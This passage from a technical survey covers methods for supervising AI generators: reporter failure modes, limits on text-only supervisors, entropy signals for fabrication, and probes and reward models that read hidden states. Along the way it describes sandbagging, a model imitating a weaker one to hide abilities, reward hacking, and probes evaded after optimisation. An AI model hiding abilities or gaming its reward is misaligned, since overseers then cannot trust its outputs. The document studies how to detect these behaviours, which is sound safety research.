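- A third compresses the hidden state so that it still answers many questions but no longer reveals the footage. The most efficient compression might store what a person would believe and discard the rest. The center was unsure whether this would be computationally feasible.

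These counterexamples show that a method could fail, but not how often it would. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works however training shapes the predictor, so they rejected any method for which they found a plausible failure. Christiano put the chance that such a method exists at about 50 percent.

Experiments on real models give some reason for optimism. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites work by Mallen and Belrose on "quirky" language models, in which linear probes recovered correct answers from the hidden states even when the models' outputs were wrong. The paper's own method trains a second persona inside the model, with access to the same hidden states. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a model under many levels of oversight quality, so that users can later ask for the answer an ideal evaluator would approve. This depends on the model extrapolating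 correctly, since two models could behave identically at every level used in training and differ at the ideal one. Researchers can check methods like these on questions whose answers they know, but in the SmartVault people most need the reporter for questions whose answers they cannot check.

### One question in two possible worlds

In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) prove two theorems that they present as limits on supervisors who see only text. One of their examples is the question of what Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. An honest generator should state the conclusion in world A, where the study exists, and abstain in world B, where neither the study nor the researcher exists.

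Their representational theorem has three premises:

- The same question can be answerable in one world and unanswerable in another.
- The generator's probability of giving each response depends only on the question.
- An honest generator gives the correct answer in world A with probability at least 1 − ε, and abstains in world B with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is less than 0.5.

The generator has the same response probabilities in both worlds because the question is the same. It cannot both answer and abstain, so the probabilities of these two responses add up to at most 1. Honesty in both worlds would require them to add up to at least 2(1 − ε), which is greater than 1. If ε = 0.1, they would have to add up to at least 1.8.

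The proof is valid, but the theorem limits what the generator can know about the world, not what a supervisor can see. The same weights and question produce the same hidden states in both worlds, so reading those states would not reveal which world the generator was in. Token probabilities, which Mason and Anand recommend giving to supervisors, would also be identical. The generator can learn which world it is in only from outside information, such as a search result.

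Mason and Anand say the theorem still holds if the generator retrieves documents, as long as the supervisor sees only the text. But the documents may differ between the two worlds, and if they do, a generator that uses them no longer satisfies the second premise. The premise is also doubtful for a trained model that relies on memory. If the study had existed, the training data might have mentioned it, and the model's weights would then be different.

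### Answers that are too expensive to check

Their learnability theorem covers generators that can read retrieved documents. A supervisor rewards the generator's responses but has a limited budget for checking them. The theorem assumes that:

- the supervisor sees the question and the response, and finds out whether the response is correct only if the check is within budget
- some plausible response, such as an invented summary of Yamamoto's study, is too expensive to check in either world
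- the reward depends only on what the supervisor observes
- the training update depends only on that observation and the reward

In both worlds, the supervisor sees the same question, the same summary and no check result, so it gives the same reward. The expected update to the generator's weights is therefore also the same. The supervisor can reward or penalise unverified summaries, but it cannot encourage the summary in world A and discourage it in world B.

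Mason and Anand conclude that no learning algorithm can converge to honest behaviour in both worlds. Their computer-checked proof shows only that the updates are identical, and they argue informally for the rest. The informal step is weak because, in ordinary reinforcement learning, the update also depends on the documents the generator read, so equal rewards can still change the weights differently in the two worlds.

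The generator could also learn from questions that are easy enough for the supervisor to check. Suppose it is rewarded on these questions for answering when its documents contain the study in question and for abstaining when they don't. It might then apply the same rule to Yamamoto's study, although no reward in that case favours doing so. Another generator might learn to abstain only on questions that are easy to check, and it would earn the same rewards. As with the two reporters, the rewards don't determine which generator training will produce.

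Hidden states could help the supervisor here, because different documents lead to different states. But the supervisor could also read the documents, which would probably be easier to interpret than the hidden states.

### Entropy as extra output

Mason and Anand also ran an experiment on four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They asked each model 200 questions, half of which had known answers. The other half had no correct answer, because they were about invented people, events or citations, or about things the model could not know, such as future events. For each token of a reply, Mason and Anand calculated the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. This calculation requires more output than the text of the reply, but it doesn't require access to hidden states.

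Entropy separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.757. Response length reached 0.63, and no combination of text features exceeded 0.70. Mason and Anand then used these signals to choose which replies to check, and replaced any fabrications they found with abstentions. Without checks, 75.8 percent of replies were acceptable. The table shows how this rose as they checked more.

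| How they chose replies to check | 10% checked | 20% checked | 30% checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response length | 79.2 | 82.8 | 87.6 |
| Entropy | 81.7 | 86.7 | 90.2 |
| Entropy, with a lookup for citations | 81.1 | 87.7 | 91.8 |

If every check corrected any error it found, checking replies at random would give about 78.2, 80.6 and 83.1 percent. Entropy is clearly useful, but it beats response length by only 2.5 to 3.9 points.

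The models' stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.28 to 0.36, because they expressed the most confidence in plausible fabrications. Reversing the ranking would give 0.64 to 0.72, so a scorer that had learned to score confident statements lower could do almost as well as one using entropy. This is evidence against Mason and Anand's claim that the text carries no reliable signal, although the reversal might not hold for other models or questions.

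The text baselines were also weak. Whether a question has an answer is a property of the question, so a capable text verifier might recognise an invented treaty by reading about it, but Mason and Anand didn't test a trained verifier. They also found that the four models' entropies rose and fell together across questions (rank correlation 0.762), and concluded that the signal reflects the question more than the particular model. If so, another model could supply much of the same signal by answering the question itself.

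The entropy signal reverses for citations, because models produce fake references fluently but are less certain about the details of real ones. Honest refusals also have low entropy, so they resemble confidently stated facts, and the signal will become less useful as models learn to refuse. The direction of the paper's main result is also unclear, because one figure caption gives fabrications higher entropy than known facts and another gives them lower entropy.

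### What a judge can establish

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, bases a theory of evaluation on what the judge can tell apart. A judge's perception *P* divides all possible inputs into cells, with two inputs in the same cell if the judge cannot distinguish them. Any verdict is a function *g* of what the judge perceives. If *P*(*s*₁) = *P*(*s*₂), then *g*(*P*(*s*₁)) = *g*(*P*(*s*₂)), so every input in a cell receives the same verdict.

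In Mahran's example, a solution has valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer from 0 to 9, which makes 20 possible solutions. A judge that reads only the final answer groups these into ten cells, each containing one valid and one flawed solution. The judge tests a model by sending it a solution and accepting any reply that the judge cannot distinguish from that solution.

A model that reads both the reasoning and the answer can pass by always returning a valid solution with the same final answer, and a model that reads only the answer can give the same replies. But a model that misreads 8 as 3 must respond the same way to both digits, so it will fail at least one of the two cases.

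If a model passes on every input, it can make every distinction the judge can, but the test cannot show whether it can make more. Failure shows a missing distinction only if the model knows how the judge perceives solutions and is trying to pass.

Adding a judge that reads the reasoning makes the test more demanding. A model that understands the reasoning can now prove it by passing. But if it keeps returning valid solutions instead, it will fail on flawed ones exactly as a model that cannot read the reasoning would.

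A model that can make every distinction a weaker model makes could, in principle, reply to every input exactly as the weaker model would. No evaluator that sees only the replies could then distinguish the two models. If the imitation is imperfect, the evaluator needs to find an input for which it can tell the replies apart. Even that would show only that the models differ, not that one is hiding an ability.

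The theorem shows that suitable replies exist, but not that a real model could compute them all. Computing them would require information about how the weaker model behaves, including its mistakes. Mahran also treats distinctions as all-or-nothing and assumes that the same input always gets the same reply. If replies are random, a model that cannot distinguish two inputs could pass on both by luck, but the probability is at most 1/4, or 1/4ᵐ if the judge tests each input *m* times.

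Probes have a similar limit because they can also give different hidden states the same score. For example, a probe whose score depends only on the sum of two numbers in the hidden state gives (3, 2) and (1, 4) the same score, even if the difference between the two numbers records whether the model knows an answer. Equal scores therefore don't prove that the hidden states are the same, although different scores do prove that they differ. So a probe's failure to detect knowledge doesn't establish that the model lacks it, unless the probe preserves every distinction between hidden states.

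Changing the generator can provide new evidence. Mahran discusses experiments in which Tice and colleagues (2025) added random noise to models' weights. When a system instruction told the models to underperform, noise significantly raised their scores in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark. Models that were already performing as well as they could got worse. These results are consistent with the theory, because a model with altered weights is a different model and may give different replies.

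### Exact and approximate equivalence

Two different states of the same generator rarely produce identical outputs if the scorer receives exact token probabilities. Hu and colleagues' result implies that two different texts almost never lead to the same distribution. Identical outputs are much more common when the scorer sees less. For example, suppose a service always returns the most probable token. If one state gives three candidate tokens scores of 5, 3 and 2, and another gives them 5, 4 and 2, the service returns the top-scoring token, "6", in both cases, however many times the scorer queries it.

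Different generators can also give the same output on every input, as the rescaled network shows, but two separately trained models are very unlikely to do so. Agreeing on a limited set of labelled cases is far easier, because many different functions can fit the same cases. The two reporters are therefore a more realistic concern than perfect imitation of a weaker model.

If two possibilities are only approximately equivalent, a scorer can tell them apart in principle, though it may need a huge number of answers. Let *D* be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their output distributions, measured with natural logarithms. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, implies that when the two possibilities are equally likely, the best accuracy after *n* independent answers is at most

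½ + ½√(*nD*/2)

In the earlier example, recalling a fact raised the probability of the token 6 from 0.844 to about 0.845, which gives a *D* of about 0.0000066. After 1,000 answers, no scorer could be right more than 52.9 percent of the time. The formula also implies that 98 percent accuracy requires at least 280,000 answers, but the actual number needed is about 1.2 million.

Very similar outputs can also come from very different hidden states. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that a small Kullback–Leibler divergence between models' output distributions does not guarantee similar representations, and they observed dissimilar representations in image models too. They also define another measure of how close output distributions are, and closeness by that measure does imply similar representations. In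 experiments on synthetic data, wider networks were closer by this measure and had more similar representations.

A difference can also be large but rare. Suppose a direct translator and a human simulator disagree in only one situation in 10,000. A random test of 1,000 situations has about a 10 percent chance of including a disagreement. Someone with both reporters could search for disagreements and investigate them, but someone with only one has nothing to compare it with. Even if the test did include successful tampering, the person labelling it would believe the footage.

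## When a verifier or reward model can read hidden states directly

A scorer that reads the generator's hidden states may be able to distinguish two states that lead to the same output. Its developers need access to those states, which requires the company's permission if a company owns the generator. They also need to fit a reader to the states and keep it working when the generator changes.

### Saving the states or recomputing them

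Software can save the generator's hidden states as it generates text, which takes more storage. Someone with the generator's weights can also re-encode the finished text later, which takes more computation.

Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, computes a vector of 4,096 numbers for each token in each of its 36 layers. In *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, Schmitt-Ulms calculates that saving four layers for a text of about 8,000 tokens takes 268 MB at two bytes per number. A 5,000-token answer would take 5,000 × 4 × 4,096 × 2 bytes, or about 164 MB. The table extends this calculation, leaving out the prompt.

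| What is saved | One answer | One million answers |
|---|---|---|
| Token numbers, at four bytes each | 20 KB | 20 GB |
| One layer, final token only | 8 KB | 8 GB |
| One layer, every token | 41 MB | 41 TB |
| Four layers, every token | 164 MB | 164 TB |
| All 36 layers, every token | 1.5 GB | 1,500 TB |

Re-encoding needs about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so a 5,000-token answer takes about 80 trillion, plus a smaller number for attention. Kuang and colleagues' text model, which is about the same size, took 172 milliseconds to score 4,096 tokens. At that rate, re-encoding one answer would take about 0.2 seconds, and a million would take about 58 hours on one processor.

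Saving the hidden states is therefore better for a reader that needs only a few vectors or must score an answer while the generator is still writing it. Re-encoding suits research because the researcher can store the tokens and decide later which layers to examine, but it requires the exact tokens, the system prompt and the same version of the weights.

The recomputed states may still differ slightly from the originals. Schmitt-Ulms warns of bugs caused by small mismatches between the states from vLLM, a program for running language models, and those from the Transformers library. SGLang, a similar program, has a setting that makes its calculations repeatable. SGLang can also store the key-value cache at lower precision to save memory. The generator then writes its answer using rounded keys and values, so re-encoding at full precision won't reproduce the states exactly.

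These differences may not matter much in practice, since Oldfield and colleagues' monitors worked almost as well on recomputed states as on live ones. Still, it is safest to train a reader on states obtained the same way as those it will later score.

### What current software returns

According to Modular's *ModelOutputs*, a documentation page for another program that runs language models, the program returns no hidden states by default except during speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the main model checks them all at once. Some draft models take the main model's hidden states as input, so the software already needs a way to pass them along.

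vLLM makes use of this. Since version 0.18.0, it has been able to send the states to a dummy draft model that does nothing except store them, and a second component then writes them to a file. The first version saved only the states for the prompt. To get the states behind an answer, a user had to submit the finished answer as part of a new prompt, which is re-encoding. The current documentation, vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction*, describes a setting that also saves the states for generated tokens. The operator chooses the layers when starting the server.

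SGLang can return hidden states for individual requests, but this setting is off by default. It can also return the log-probabilities of the most probable tokens. *vLLM Hook*, an add-on for vLLM, is faster than vLLM's own method when the reader needs only the final token, and it uses less GPU memory.

### Fitting a reader

A reader needs labelled examples of its target, but sometimes not many. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a linear probe on the hidden states of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model that judges other models' answers to science questions. The probe is scored by macro-F1, which weights each class equally and is 1 for a perfect classifier. It scored 0.767 with examples from 50 questions, 0.805 with 100, and 0.834 with 1,000.

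Those probes read only the last token's state, and that choice mattered more than the complexity of the probe. Averaging the states over all tokens lowered the score with 1,000 questions to 0.761, slightly below what the last-token probe scored with 50. A small neural network did no better than the linear probe, and averaging the last four layers raised the score only to 0.839.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) uses a probe that learns which tokens to give weight to, since a sign of the target may appear anywhere in a long answer. Probes that used the last token or a simple average were too sensitive to the length of the answer. To choose a layer, the paper trains separate probes on five of the model's 36 layers and keeps the one that does best on held-out examples.

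A verifier or reward model trained to read one generator's hidden states usually needs a trained converter, like KV-PRM's, to read another's, because the same position in a vector can represent different things in each generator.

### What a shared origin provides

A reward model that starts as a copy of the generator avoids some of this work. In *DiT-Reward*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this on image generation, starting their reward model from the weights of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. This open image generator works on a compressed version of the image, called a latent, which a decoder turns into pixels at the end. The reward model takes the prompt and the latent, adds a little noise because the generator learned from noisy latents, and averages the hidden states across the image in each of four layers. A small network turns these averages into a score, and training makes the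 score higher for images people preferred than for the ones they rejected.

The comparison model, HPSv3, is built on a separate vision-language model and trained on the same data mixture. The table shows how often each reward model agreed with people about which of two images was better.

| Reward model | ImageReward | PickScore | HPDv2 | HPDv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | 66.8 | 65.1 | 85.4 | 76.9 |
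| DiT-Reward, generator weights frozen | 57.5 | 60.9 | 78.0 | 72.3 |
| DiT-Reward, all layers trained | 67.0 | 66.7 | 85.6 | 77.6 |

The frozen generator's states contain usable information about human preferences, but not enough to match HPSv3. With further training, DiT-Reward outperforms HPSv3 by 0.2 to 1.6 points.

The shared origin has a clearer effect on speed. DiT-Reward takes 154 milliseconds to score an image from its pixels but 54 milliseconds from the latent, because it skips decoding and re-encoding. HPSv3 takes 89 milliseconds. DiT-Reward can use the latent only if the generator has the same latent format.

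Yang and colleagues also used DiT-Reward and HPSv3 to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. With GPT-5 as the judge, images from the generator trained with DiT-Reward averaged 7.41 out of 10 across 18 checkpoints, compared with 7.18 for HPSv3. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the averages were 7.02 and 6.61. DiT-Reward had the higher overall score at every checkpoint, but its images matched their prompts slightly less well.

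These gains may come from building a reward model on an image generator in general, rather than on this particular one. The training experiment didn't test this, because it included no reward model built on a different image generator. DiT-Reward also computes new hidden states from the finished latent rather than reading the states that produced the image, so the closest equivalent in language is a text verifier that starts from a copy of the generator.

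### Keeping up with a changing generator

Reinforcement learning changes the generator's weights, and with them its hidden states, so a reader fitted beforehand may become less accurate.

How fast this happens depends on how much the generator changes. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports a preliminary comparison of several open models with versions trained by reinforcement learning alone. Each model's hidden states were almost identical before and after this training, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 (1 means the same direction), and the AUROC of a probe fitted to the original model changed by at most 0.002. According to the paper, these models had changed too little to test whether a probe survives reinforcement learning in general. Distilled models, which learn from another model's outputs, had changed more,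 with average similarities between 0.79 and 0.96, but linear probes still transferred to them, as the paper's title indicates.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents R2M, a reward model that reads the generator's hidden states and is updated throughout training. R2M starts with an ordinary text reward model, which turns the prompt and answer into a single vector. It uses this vector as the query in an attention step, with keys and values computed from the generator's last-layer states at every token. It then mixes the attention output with the original vector and converts the mixture into a score. The original vector has all the weight at first, and its share falls as training goes on.

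After each update to the generator, R2M collects new hidden states and trains the attention step and the scoring layer, while the rest of the reward model stays frozen. For each prompt, it takes the answers it scored highest and lowest and learns to widen the gap between their scores. A second training objective spreads out the scores of the whole group of answers. R2M learns from its own rankings, with no new human labels, so it could reinforce its own mistakes.

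Huang and colleagues tested R2M with RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average reward for the other answers to the same prompt. The table gives win rates, adjusted for answer length, on AlpacaEval 2, which tests how well models follow general instructions.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 | 22.9 |
| RLOO, fixed text reward model | 21.9 | 28.4 |
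| RLOO, updating only the scoring layer | 23.2 | 31.0 |
| RLOO, hidden states but no updates to the reader | 15.8 | 24.4 |
| RLOO with R2M | 24.8 | 34.5 |

On a summarization task, R2M raised the win rate from 75.3 to 81.6 percent. The reward model's accuracy on held-out human preferences also rose, from 72.3 percent to 77.4 percent after training with Qwen and 78.6 percent after training with Llama.

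Giving the reward model hidden states without training it to use them made the results worse. For Llama, this setup had a win rate of 24.4 percent, close to the 25.4 percent that Huang and colleagues got when they replaced the states with random noise. Updating the scoring layer accounts for some of R2M's gain, but R2M is still 1.6 and 3.5 points ahead of the version that only updates that layer.

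This doesn't show that the reader needs the generator's *current* states. Unlike random noise, states from a frozen copy of the original generator would contain plenty of information about the answer. If they worked as well as the current states, the benefit would come from a second model's representation of the text rather than from tracking the generator's changes. Huang and colleagues' main comparisons don't include this control.

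They also offer a theorem in support of R2M. Let ε be the average error in the reward, and let γ be the average cosine similarity between the vector that R2M computes and an ideal one that reflects true human preferences. *C* is a constant, and *A* grows as the generator's answers drift away from those it gave at the start. The theorem states that

ε(R2M) ≤ *C*√(1 − γ) + *A*

ε(text only) ≤ *C* + *A*

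R2M's bound is lower whenever γ is greater than 0. The theorem assumes that γ is never negative and that a reward model with the ideal vector would make no errors if the answers had not drifted. Neither assumption is easy to check, because nobody can observe the ideal vector.

A lower upper bound also doesn't guarantee a smaller error. If *C* is 1, γ is 0.36 and *A* is 0.2, the bounds are 1.0 for R2M and 1.2 for the text model, but R2M's actual error could be 0.9 and the text model's 0.3. The formula also contradicts Huang and colleagues' claim that the benefit becomes more pronounced as the answers drift further. In this example, R2M lowers the bound by 0.2 however large *A* is, which is 17 percent of the text model's bound when *A* is 0.2 but 10 percent when *A* is 1. The case for R2M therefore depends on the experiments.

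### A penalty based on energy loss

A hidden-state measure can also be a fixed formula that needs no labels. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines the energy of a hidden state as the sum of the absolute values of its numbers. A layer's energy loss is the energy of its input minus the energy of its output, averaged over the tokens in the answer. If the last layer's input for one token is (3, −2, 1) and its output is (1, −1, 2), the energy falls from 6 to 4, a loss of 2.

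Miao and colleagues found that energy loss in the last layer rose during reinforcement learning. It rose most for answers that scored well with the reward model but that GPT-4 identified as exploiting it. Their method, EPPO, therefore lowers the reward when the energy loss differs from that of the model before reinforcement learning:

adjusted reward = reward − η |Δ*E*(before) − Δ*E*(now)|

Here Δ*E* is the energy loss for a given prompt, and η sets the strength of the penalty. If η is 0.1 and the energy loss rises from 20 to 35, the reward falls by 1.5. The penalty applies equally to a decrease, although Miao and colleagues observed only increases. The reward itself still comes from a text reward model.

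GPT-4 compared answers from Llama-3-8B trained with EPPO to answers from the same model trained with other methods. The table gives the percentages of comparisons that EPPO won and lost, and the rest were ties. PPO is the standard algorithm that EPPO modifies. The KL penalty discourages changes in the model's token probabilities. InfoRM is a reward model designed to be harder to exploit.

| Opponent | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | AlpacaFarm | Summaries |
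|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 76 to 7 | 78 to 10 | 68 to 12 | 66 to 13 |
| PPO with KL penalty | 59 to 11 | 46 to 21 | 51 to 20 | 57 to 18 |
| PPO with length penalty | 69 to 9 | 52 to 18 | 58 to 16 | 46 to 22 |
| PPO with InfoRM | 40 to 21 | 48 to 20 | 39 to 25 | 38 to 25 |

EPPO won more often than it lost against every method it was compared with, including penalties that use only the output. InfoRM with the energy penalty also beat InfoRM alone on all four test sets. This is good evidence that the measure is useful during training, though GPT-4 both identified the exploitative answers and judged the results.

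Why it works is less certain. Miao and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, higher energy loss lowers an upper bound on the mutual information between the prompt and the answer. As with R2M, lowering the upper bound doesn't prove that the mutual information itself falls. Miao and colleagues also measured relevance directly and found that in several models it declined as energy loss increased.

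### Hidden-state scores as training rewards

Like any learned reward, a score computed from hidden states can become less accurate if training optimises the generator against it for too long. Several 2026 results suggest that such scores can still be useful rewards, and that readers of the hidden states can often recover the target after this training.

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to reduce false claims by Gemma-3-12B. Some probes find factual claims in an answer and estimate whether each one is false. When these probes flag a claim, the generator keeps, retracts or corrects it. Other probes then score the retraction or correction, and this score is part of the reward. Prasad and colleagues trained the probes on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web. Scoring with a probe was about 90 times cheaper than using Gemini.

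The complete system, which generated 32 possible corrections and chose the best, made 58 percent fewer false claims than the original model. Only 10 of those 58 percentage points came from the generator itself making fewer false claims. Another 13 came from fixing flagged claims, and 35 came from inserting the corrections into the answer as the generator wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The original model, without any reinforcement learning, made roughly 31 percent fewer false claims when it used the same probes and inserted corrections.

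During training, the reward probes read the hidden states of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the new text, not the states of the model being trained. This keeps the probes from becoming outdated as the trained model changes, but the reward then depends only on the text, so a text verifier with a copy of the original model could compute it.

In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) examined whether probes remain accurate after being used in training. When a probe's score only determined which answers to reinforce, the probe stayed largely reliable. When the training algorithm also traced the score back through the hidden states, it could change how the model represented the same answer. The original probe then became much less accurate in experiments on reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without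 doing the task properly. A new linear probe fitted to the trained model recovered the information.

Refitting also worked in their experiments on sycophancy (agreeing with users regardless of the facts) in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. But refitting requires new labelled examples from the trained model, and these may be hard to find if training has made the behaviour rare.

In another experiment, Fel and colleagues rewarded a model for avoiding harmful answers. Training with a fixed reader on a frozen copy of the original model reduced harmful answers more than training with readers they kept updating, at the same level of usefulness, and left the model easier to monitor. R2M is based on the opposite idea, that the reader should keep up with the generator as it changes. The two results don't directly conflict, because the tasks and the ways of updating differ, but they make it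 more important that R2M lacks a frozen-copy control.

Fel and colleagues also identify a target that a single output can't reveal. If a model scores job applicants, a text verifier can see that a résumé mentions the applicant's gender, but not whether the score depends on it. Their method measures how much the score changes when the hidden state's representation of gender changes, and training can penalise that change directly. A text verifier could get similar evidence by changing the gender in many résumés and comparing the scores, if it could have the model score the edited versions.

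Both *Features as Rewards* and the study by Fel and colleagues come from Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpreting models' internal states. Replications by other groups would make the findings more convincing.

### Permission to read the states

Anyone who runs an open model can save its hidden states. A customer of a closed model usually receives only text, and sometimes a few token probabilities, and typically can't see the system prompt or any withheld reasoning. Access to the hidden states would therefore add the most information for these customers, who are also the least likely to have that access.

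A company could share some of this information without releasing the hidden states by running a probe itself and publishing the result with each answer. Suppose a probe can tell whether the earlier generator recalled a fact or guessed, with 90 percent accuracy in both cases. The probe's one-bit result then carries about 0.53 bits of information about the internal state, compared with 0.047 bits for the tone of the answer. A user who relies on the probe will be right about whether the generator recalled or guessed 90 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for a user who relies on tone.

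The user would have to trust the company's claim about the probe's accuracy. An outside evaluator could check that claim by running the model on questions with known labels, if the company let the evaluator use the same probe and model version that customers receive. The evaluator would need more access to look for something the company's probe doesn't measure, because that would involve choosing the prompts, layers and tokens and training new probes.

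The evaluator could do this work on the company's own computers and keep only the scores, without taking away a copy of the weights. Companies have good reason to restrict the export of raw hidden states. Nikolaou and colleagues recovered complete texts from hidden states, so a file of them can expose private conversations. An agreement to let evaluators work inside a company would therefore need to specify whether they can read hidden states and train their own probes, and what they can take with them.
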